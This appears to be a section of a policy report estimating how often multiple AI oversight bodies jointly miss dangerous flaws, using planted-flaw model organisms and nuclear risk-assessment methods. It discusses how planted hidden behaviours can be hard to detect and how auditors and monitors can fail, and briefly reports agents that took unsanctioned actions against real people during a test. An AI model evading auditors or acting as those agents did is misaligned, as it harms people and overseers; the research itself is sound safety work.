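Some models barely show the flaws planted in them. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked whether each of 13 AuditBench models showed its planted behavior on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than an unaltered model did. Only seven met both conditions. At that rate, organizers would have to build about 113 models to get 61 usable ones. If they skipped the check, they would record auditors as missing flaws that the models barely showed.

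A planted flaw may also be easier to find than a natural one. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow training on one behavior changes only a small part of a model, which may make the behavior unrealistically easy for auditors to trace. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) compared 61 small models and found that more realistic training often made the planted behavior harder to detect from a model's internal activity.

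Planting a flaw can also damage a model in ways that make the flaw harder to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined 80 published models with a hidden decision rule. The models kept only 86% of the original model's conversation score and 47% of its score for natural-looking reasoning. When the researchers retrained the models by another method, both scores recovered significantly. One tool for reading internal activity improved most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most.

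These effects can bias estimates of joint misses by favoring one auditor's tools over another's. If the planting method leaves traces in the model's internal activity, an auditor that examines this activity will seem to complement behavioral tests more than it would in practice. Organizers can reduce the bias by using several planting methods and reporting results for each. Wang and colleagues also recommend blending the altered model with the original, which preserves more of the model's normal abilities but can weaken the flaw. Another option is to recreate flaws that developers found in real models only after release, if the auditors do not already know about them.

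Auditors may learn the style of the people who build the flawed models. Shenoy and colleagues told their auditors the answer after each audit, which gave them practice against a single saboteur. Anyone can also practice on AuditBench, because its models are public. Using several building teams, withholding feedback until the end and making new models for each exercise would help, but would cost more.

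The best course is to let each auditor use its usual AI tools and record which ones it used. Giving every auditor the same assistant would create some of the correlation that organizers set out to measure, and banning AI tools may hide correlation that exists in ordinary work.

Even a perfect exercise would test only whether auditors can detect flaws, because every auditor gets access to the models and a clear mandate, and none loses a client by reporting a flaw. Of the failures in the fault tree, it covers unsuitable tests and wrong readings, but not missing mandates, missing access or findings that nobody passes on. Gujarat's pollution auditors might have done well in such an exercise while filing false reports for the plants that paid them.

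Covert tests would come closer to real conditions. A developer could submit an altered model for an ordinary review and tell only a referee about the flaw. The test would also show whether the auditor reported what it found. Such tests would work only occasionally, and the referee would have to step in before a regulator acted on the report. A developer could not arrange a test of its own influence on the auditor.

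### Who could run it

An AI exercise could be organized like the steel trials. Representatives of the participating countries formed a managing group, a European Commission research center ran the program, and a referee laboratory had a separate role. The countries contributed test plates, inspection teams and expertise. For AI, several governments could form the managing group, and the host could be an organization that does not audit developers. UK AISI has built altered models, but it should not build the ones that test its own auditors.

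A later nuclear program tested established and experimental methods separately. Commercial inspection companies took blind tests, while teams with newer techniques took open ones (Meyer and Heasler, 2017, *Results of Blind Testing for the Program to Assess the Reliability*). AI overseers could do the same, so that poor results from an unfinished tool for reading a model's internal activity would not count against the body trying it.

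Organizers can avoid much of the dangerous material by using harmless stand-ins. The UK game hid abilities such as answering science questions and solving hacking puzzles. A chemistry exercise could hide knowledge of an invented class of compounds. Stand-ins don't test whether auditors would recognize a real weapon recipe, so a few models might need real dangerous knowledge. Those models should stay on the host's computers, and auditors should work on them under supervision.

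The host should also cut the models off from the internet. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cyber test in July 2026 in which agents had open internet access and some of their safety filters were off. The agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organizations. However, isolation would hide any flaw that appears only when a model is online.

The host could publish the miss rates but should keep the list of jointly missed flaws confidential until the bodies have improved their methods. By then the bodies would know what to look for, so the next exercise would need new flaws.

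## Unforeseen hazards, and whether to put a number on oversight

Organizers can plant only flaws they have thought of, so neither an exercise with planted flaws nor a calculation based on its results can show how often overseers miss a kind of danger that nobody has imagined.

### Three kinds of uncertainty

NUREG-1855, the NRC's guide to uncertainty in risk assessment, separates randomness from lack of knowledge. A risk model already describes randomness, such as whether a working pump will fail tonight. Lack of knowledge comes in three kinds.

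| Kind | What analysts are unsure of | Example in AI oversight | Usual nuclear treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter uncertainty | The values that go into the model | Whether β is 0.2 or 0.4 | Give each value a probability distribution |
| Model uncertainty | Which of several reasonable models to use, when none is clearly more correct | Whether shared causes defeat every body or only some | Compare the results under different models |
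| Completeness uncertainty | Risks that the model leaves out, known or unknown | A dangerous ability that nobody tests for | Calculate a worst case for known gaps, and keep safety margins for unknown ones |

Parameter uncertainty can raise the expected joint miss rate as well as widen the range around it. Suppose two bodies err independently, and analysts use the same data to estimate a single miss rate for both. The rate is equally likely to be 10% or 30%. Squaring the 20% average gives a joint miss rate of 4%. But both bodies have the same rate, so the joint rate is either 1% or 9%, which averages 5%. For three bodies, the average is 1.4% instead of 0.8%. The NRC calls this the state-of-knowledge correlation.

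The agency gives the treatment of common-cause failure as one example of an assumption that analysts make because they are uncertain which model is right. In the earlier three-body example with a β of 0.3, the joint miss rate ranged from 1.8% to 6.3% depending only on that assumption. More data on pairs would not narrow that range.

Nuclear assessments have known gaps. Some plants have not modeled earthquakes. Most assessments also leave out the effects of aging equipment and of how an organization works, partly because specialists have not agreed on a method. Leaving out organizational effects matters here because an analysis of overseers is mostly about how organizations work.

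### Hazards on nobody's list

Let u be the share of dangerous flaws that no body's test plan covers, and let J be the joint miss rate for the rest. If the bodies find only what they test for, then

P(all miss) = u + (1 − u)J.

These flaws count as misses if the bodies had the access and the mandate to look for them. Adding bodies can reduce J but not u, unless a new body has a different plan. In the table, each body misses 20% of the flaws its plan covers.

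| Bodies | Plans cover everything, independent misses | 5% of flaws on no plan, independent misses | 5% of flaws on no plan, β = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 24% | 24% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 5.0% | 10.7% |

The effect resembles the floor of βQ in the beta-factor model, but u is harder to measure. An exercise with 299 planted flaws and no joint misses would support a claim that J is below 1%, but it would not support any claim about u.

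Overseers could roughly estimate u from past discoveries. If developers and users found 60 dangerous flaws last year, and 6 were of a kind that no test plan had covered the year before, u was at least about 10% among the flaws discovered. Other unlisted flaws may remain undiscovered.

A body that explores a model without a fixed list can reduce u. If it found 30% of the unlisted flaws, the 5% floor would fall to 3.5%. Jackson and colleagues welcome a move toward open-ended tests that resemble real conditions, such as the simulated networks on which UK AISI tests hacking. Tests on these networks may reveal an unexpected method of attack, but are less likely to reveal a danger unrelated to hacking.

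### When the calculation itself is wrong

A very low estimate can be less informative than the chance that somebody made a mistake in producing it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, start with a report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The report really gives the probability on the condition that its argument is sound. Write X for the catastrophe and A for a sound argument. Then

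P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

If the argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a one in 1,000 chance of happening if it is, the total probability of catastrophe is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure.

For oversight, let X mean that every body misses a given flaw. Suppose a model puts the joint miss rate at 1%, the model has a 10% chance of being wrong, and the rate would be 50% if it were. Then

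0.01 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.059, or 5.9%.

About 85% of that comes from the possibility that the model is wrong, so improving the modeled result hardly helps.

| Modeled joint miss rate | Rate after allowing for a wrong model |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 5.0% |
| 1% | 5.9% |
| 5% | 9.5% |
| 20% | 23% |

An analyst who wants to lower the 5.9% total should try to reduce the 10% chance that the model is wrong. Halving that chance brings the total down to 3.5%.

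Ord and colleagues split the chance that an argument is flawed into three parts: the background theory may be inadequate, the model may misapply it, or the calculation may contain a slip. In AI oversight, the theory could be that dangerous abilities show up in behavior, and the model could assume that all oversight bodies share the same causes of failure. If the theory has a 95% chance of being adequate, the model has a 96% chance of being adequate when the theory is, and the calculation has a 99% chance of being correct, then the whole argument has about a 90% chance of being sound.

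Their evidence suggests that such errors are common. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and transcription. A safety analysis for a particle collider in New York took about 30 steps to conclude that the risk of destroying the Earth was below 2 in a billion per year. Even an error rate of 1 in 10,000 per step would give the analysis a 0.3% chance of containing a mistake. After the collider had been running for five years, two other researchers noticed a gap in the argument. It relied partly on the Earth's survival so far, but if the Earth had been destroyed, nobody would have been around to observe it.

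Ord and colleagues accept that, in general, a flawed argument could overstate a risk as easily as understate it, but they point out that when an estimate is extremely low, almost any other value is higher. Their argument therefore applies fully to a claimed joint miss rate of 0.01% and much less to one of 20%.

The 50% figure also needs a justification. If each body misses 20% of flaws, the share that all of them miss cannexceed 20%, however wrong the dependence model is, so the total is at most 0.009 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 2.9%. The joint miss rate can reach 50% only if the individual miss rates are wrong too, which could easily happen if the bodies measured them on familiar flaws and then faced unfamiliar ones.

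A second, independent argument helps, despite another objection, that no amount of work would be enough because every argument could be flawed. If two arguments support the 1% figure and each has an independent 10% chance of being flawed, both are flawed only 1% of the time, and the total falls to 1.5%. But two analyses that use the same planted flaws can fail together, just as two overseers can. If the second argument is flawed in half the cases where the first is, the total is 3.5%.

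### The nuclear record

Nuclear engineers have tested their estimates against half a century of experience. The NRC commissioned the first thorough check, a review of the 1975 Reactor Safety Study, from seven specialists with a wide range of views on nuclear safety. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) could not tell whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low. They were sure that its error bounds were "greatly understated", partly because the study could not quantify common-cause failures. They thought its uncertainty factor of five for the final probability was too small. The study had also extended its results to about 100 reactors after analyzing only two in detail.

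The reviewers considered it impossible to list every accident sequence, so they asked whether the study had left out anything that would at least double the overall risk. Nobody had found such an omission in three years. Some reviewers concluded that unidentified sequences could add only modestly to the risk, while others had a "nagging uncertainty" that something would turn up. One reviewer, Frank von Hippel, doubted that any such analysis could establish with high confidence a core-melt probability much lower than the operating record alone could.

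The NRC responded that it no longer considered the study's overall risk figure reliable, according to a statement quoted by the campaign group WISE International. But Lewis and colleagues had also called the method sound and urged the agency to use it more. They complained that the NRC was neglecting disturbances in normal operation, small losses of coolant and human error, which the study had found to be important contributors to risk.

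The accident at Three Mile Island six months later combined all three. Touzet and colleagues say it validated the probabilistic approach, because traditional analysis had struggled to predict such a chain of equipment failures and human errors. The accident supports the study's ranking of dangers much more than its total, because one accident cannot show that an estimated rate was right.

Fukushima exposed a different weakness in 2011, when an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the plant and the cores of three reactors melted. Engineers knew that tsunamis were possible, but the wave was far higher than the plant's defenses allowed for. It also struck several reactors at once, which an assessment of a single reactor does not cover. Lewis and colleagues had been unconvinced in 1978 by the study's conclusion that earthquakes added negligibly to the risk.

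Comparing predicted with observed accident rates is a weak test of the predictions. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's study estimated about one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years. American power reactors have run for roughly 5,000 reactor-years with one melt, at Three Mile Island. The 95% interval for the true rate is about one per 200,000 reactor-years to one per 900, so the record is compatible with the prediction and also with a rate 20 times higher.

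The world's reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years. Counting Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima as three accidents gives a rate about three times the prediction, and counting the five melted cores separately gives about five times. The right count depends on whether the three Fukushima reactors that failed together are one event or three. The comparison is partly unfair to the study, which analyzed American reactors, because Chernobyl had a very different design.

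Defenders of the study argued that it had been too pessimistic. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* concluded that the study's average result was most likely 12 times too high and could not be as much as four times too low. But it agreed with the critics that the error bars were too small, and estimated that they were too small by a factor of 13. Lewis said in a television interview (The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, *Nuclear Reactors*) that he thought even Rasmussen, who had led the study, agreed that it had understated the uncertainty.

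### How AI risk assessors look for gaps

The framework of Wisakanto and colleagues is meant to reduce omissions by having assessors work through categories instead of starting from the dangers people already talk about. The categories are an AI system's capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, its affordances (such as the tools it can use) and the parts of society it could affect. Assessors ask how the system could cause harm by doing something well and by doing it badly. They then trace possible paths from the system to the harm and from the harm back to the system.

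Overseers could use such categories to compare their test plans. Suppose there are 30 combinations of six abilities and five kinds of tool, and each of three bodies has time to test 12 of them.

- If all three start from the same published list, they might cover only 14 combinations between them and leave 16 untested.
- If each chooses at random, each combination has a 0.6³ = 22% chance of escaping all three, so six or seven remain.
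- If they divide the work, they can cover all 30, with six tests left over for checking one another.

Dividing the work reduces gaps in coverage but also reduces redundancy, since most combinations would be tested by only one body. Overseers would still miss a danger that fits none of the categories. If every overseer adopted the same framework, its omissions would become a shared cause of failure.

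A formula can also miss some hazards. According to Touzet and colleagues, the framework suggests estimating likelihood by multiplying three probabilities: that a capability exists, that somebody misuses it if it does, and that harm follows. Probabilities of 50%, 20% and 10%, for example, give a likelihood of 1%. But harm that a model caused without anyone misusing it would need a different formula.

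Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that some risks are entirely unforeseen and recommend leaving ample room for them in the estimates, but it is hard to decide how much. Jackson and colleagues report that participants in the 2026 workshop on AI risk modeling found no objective test of whether a set of scenarios is large enough. Many current estimates may therefore be lower bounds. A lower bound can still help a government choose between safeguards, but it is a poor basis for declaring a system safe.

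Adding detail to a model does not necessarily help. A model with five parameters has ten pairs of parameters that might be correlated, and one with ten parameters has 45. Most current models assume the parameters are independent. Some workshop participants thought that extra detail could give a false sense of accuracy when the data are sparse. Analysts also cannot check the final result in the usual way, because the catastrophes the models describe have not happened.

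### The dispute over numbers

Officials disagreed about whether to attempt the Reactor Safety Study. Stephen Hanauer, of the agency that preceded the NRC, asked, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" Earlier estimates of accident probabilities had been wildly inconsistent, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*.

One argument for quantifying oversight is that it exposes assumptions. Two officials may both describe a pair of evaluators as "largely independent" when one has a β of 0.1 in mind and the other 0.5. Asking for a number reveals the disagreement, and asking for reasons may show that only one official knew the evaluators shared a grading model. The workshop participants wanted analysts to record the assumption behind each parameter and the evidence for it, so that others could tell when the assumption was out of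 date.

Touzet and colleagues add that numbers let decision makers compare dangers, find the step where a safeguard would help most and see which missing data matter. The calculations for AI overseers illustrate the last benefit. If each of three bodies misses 20% of flaws, increasing β from 0.1 to 0.5 raises the joint miss rate from 2.6% to 10.1%. A government with money for one study should therefore use it to investigate shared misses rather than to measure each body's own miss rate more precisely.

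That sensitivity also leaves room for manipulation. A developer could choose a β of 0.1, a critic could choose 0.5, and neither could easily prove the other wrong. Jackson and colleagues note that developers have strong commercial and geopolitical reasons to play down their systems' risks. Analysts can also unintentionally favor a desired answer. The Reactor Safety Study added to each accident category 10% of the probability of each neighboring category, which slightly raised the total. Lewis and colleagues called this "plain wrong" and said there would have been an outcry if it had lowered the estimate.

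Numbers can also seem more certain than they are. Touzet and colleagues favor quantification but warn that people give too much weight to figures that look precise. The Reactor Safety Study's executive summary, by far its most widely read part, did not emphasize the uncertainties enough, and some readers used the study to judge whether reactors were acceptable.

Another objection is that competent analysts can reach different answers from the same facts. *European benchmark exercise on common cause failure analysis* (1987) describes a 1980s exercise in which the European Commission's Joint Research Centre asked ten teams to identify, model and quantify the dependent failures in the same backup water system, at the Grohnde reactor in Germany. It was one of four exercises, and the others covered system reliability, human error and accident sequences. Poucet's *Insights from the benchmark exercises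 and impact on methodological development* (1991) says they were meant to measure the uncertainties in risk assessment.

*Benchmark exercise of the European Community on common cause failure* (1986), a contractor's report on its part in the exercise, says that the choice of method depends on the purpose of the analysis and on the data. It warns of two errors that produce "extremely pessimistic assessments" when analysts apply data from one system to another with a different number of redundant units.

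AI analysts would face the same difficulty if they used records of two overseers to predict how three would perform. American analysts have recommended two values for the mapping-up factor, 0.85 and 0.50. With a miss rate of 20% and a β of 0.3, these give joint miss rates of 5.6% and 4.0%, respectively.

A similar benchmark for AI oversight would be cheap to run. Ten teams could each use the same results from a planted-flaw exercise to estimate the joint miss rate for a larger group. If their answers ranged from 1% to 10%, a single team's interval of 3–5% would be misleadingly narrow, even if its arithmetic were correct.

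The objections are good reasons to distrust a single figure from one team, especially if the developer pays that team. They are weaker reasons to avoid numbers altogether, because a government that funds a fourth evaluator without doing a calculation is still assuming that the evaluator will catch something the other three miss.

### Fixed requirements alongside estimates

The NRC combines probabilities with engineering judgment, and nuclear regulators also impose deterministic requirements, which a plant must meet however unlikely the accident is. Touzet and colleagues give the example of a break in the reactor's cooling system. In this pass-or-fail test, the owner must show that emergency cooling would still protect the core even if the worst single failure of a safety system happened at the same time. Probabilistic analysis covers thousands of other accident sequences using realistic assumptions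 and shows which ones contribute most to the risk.

Fixed requirements can protect against unforeseen hazards because they don't depend on predicting every cause of failure. A plant that can cool its core after a large pipe break has some protection against other causes of coolant loss, including ones missing from the analysis. But fixed requirements have limits, as at Fukushima, where the tsunami exceeded what the plant's requirements assumed.

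The same division could work for AI oversight. Some requirements would apply whatever the estimated joint miss rate:

- At least one outside body has a right of access that the developer cannot refuse or delay.
- At least one body can still detect a dangerous ability if all AI graders fail, as in the block test.
- At least one body spends part of its time looking for dangers that are on nobody's list.
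- The arrangement still works if its strongest body drops out.

Estimates would then guide decisions beyond that minimum, such as whether to spend the next million dollars on another evaluator or on a different method.

Touzet and colleagues point out that firm guarantees about the behavior of today's AI models are hard to obtain because the models are opaque. Requirements on the overseers avoid some of that difficulty. For example, an inspector can check a contract for an institute's right of access without understanding how the model works. But meeting all four requirements would not show that the model is safe or that the overseers are good at their jobs.

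Safety margins are another nuclear practice that overseers could borrow. If a model becomes too dangerous to release when it can break into half of an agreed set of test networks, overseers could raise the alarm at 30%. This margin would allow for tests that understate the model's ability, but it would also cause more false alarms. It would not protect against a danger that no test measures.

### Uses that survive wide uncertainty

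An estimate can be good enough to rank options even when it is too uncertain to trust as a total. Suppose three bodies each miss 20% of flaws, and a government can either add a fourth similar body or halve β, for example by paying for separate tests. The table shows the joint miss rate under each choice.

| Current β | Three bodies now | Add a fourth body | Halve β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1.2% | 0.5% | 1.0% |
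| 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.1% | 1.7% |
| 0.3 | 6.3% | 6.0% | 3.5% |
| 0.5 | 10.1% | 10.0% | 5.3% |
| 0.8 | 16.0% | 16.0% | 8.2% |

Halving β is better whenever β is above about 0.06. The government therefore does not need to know whether β is 0.3 or 0.8, although the joint miss rate differs greatly between the two. It only needs enough evidence to rule out values near the nuclear ones. Varying an assumption to see whether the decision changes is called a sensitivity test.

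Unforeseen hazards do not affect this ranking if both options leave them equally uncovered. If 5% of flaws are on nobody's list, both joint miss rates rise, but the lower one stays lower. The ranking could change if the fourth body searched for flaws without a list. With β at 0.3, a fourth body that found 30% of the unlisted flaws would prevent 15 misses per 1,000 flaws, while one following the usual plan would prevent about 2. A developer who adapts, for example by studying the new tests, could also change the ranking.

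Setting an upper limit on a claimed benefit takes even less information. If a safety team misses no more than 5% of the kinds of flaw covered by the test plans, an additional evaluator can catch at most 50 more per 1,000. This limit holds whatever the value of β, so an evaluator that promised to catch 100 more would be wrong.

The estimates are much less suited to uses that depend on the absolute level, such as certifying that a joint miss rate is below a fixed limit, adding up the total risk of an AI catastrophe, or comparing two developers' rates when each developer chose its own β. Lewis and colleagues generally advised against using the nuclear method to determine absolute probabilities without adequate data and a measured uncertainty, but they supported using it to find accident sequences and calculate bounds.

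A regulator might want proof that the overseers would all miss fewer than 1% of dangerous flaws. Suppose the failure model puts that rate at zero, but there is a 2% chance that the model is wrong, in which case the overseers would all miss 50% of the flaws. The expected rate would then be at least 1%, which is too high. The regulator could reasonably require a test on 299 planted flaws in which at least one overseer catches each flaw, as long as it described the result as evidence about only those kinds of flaw.
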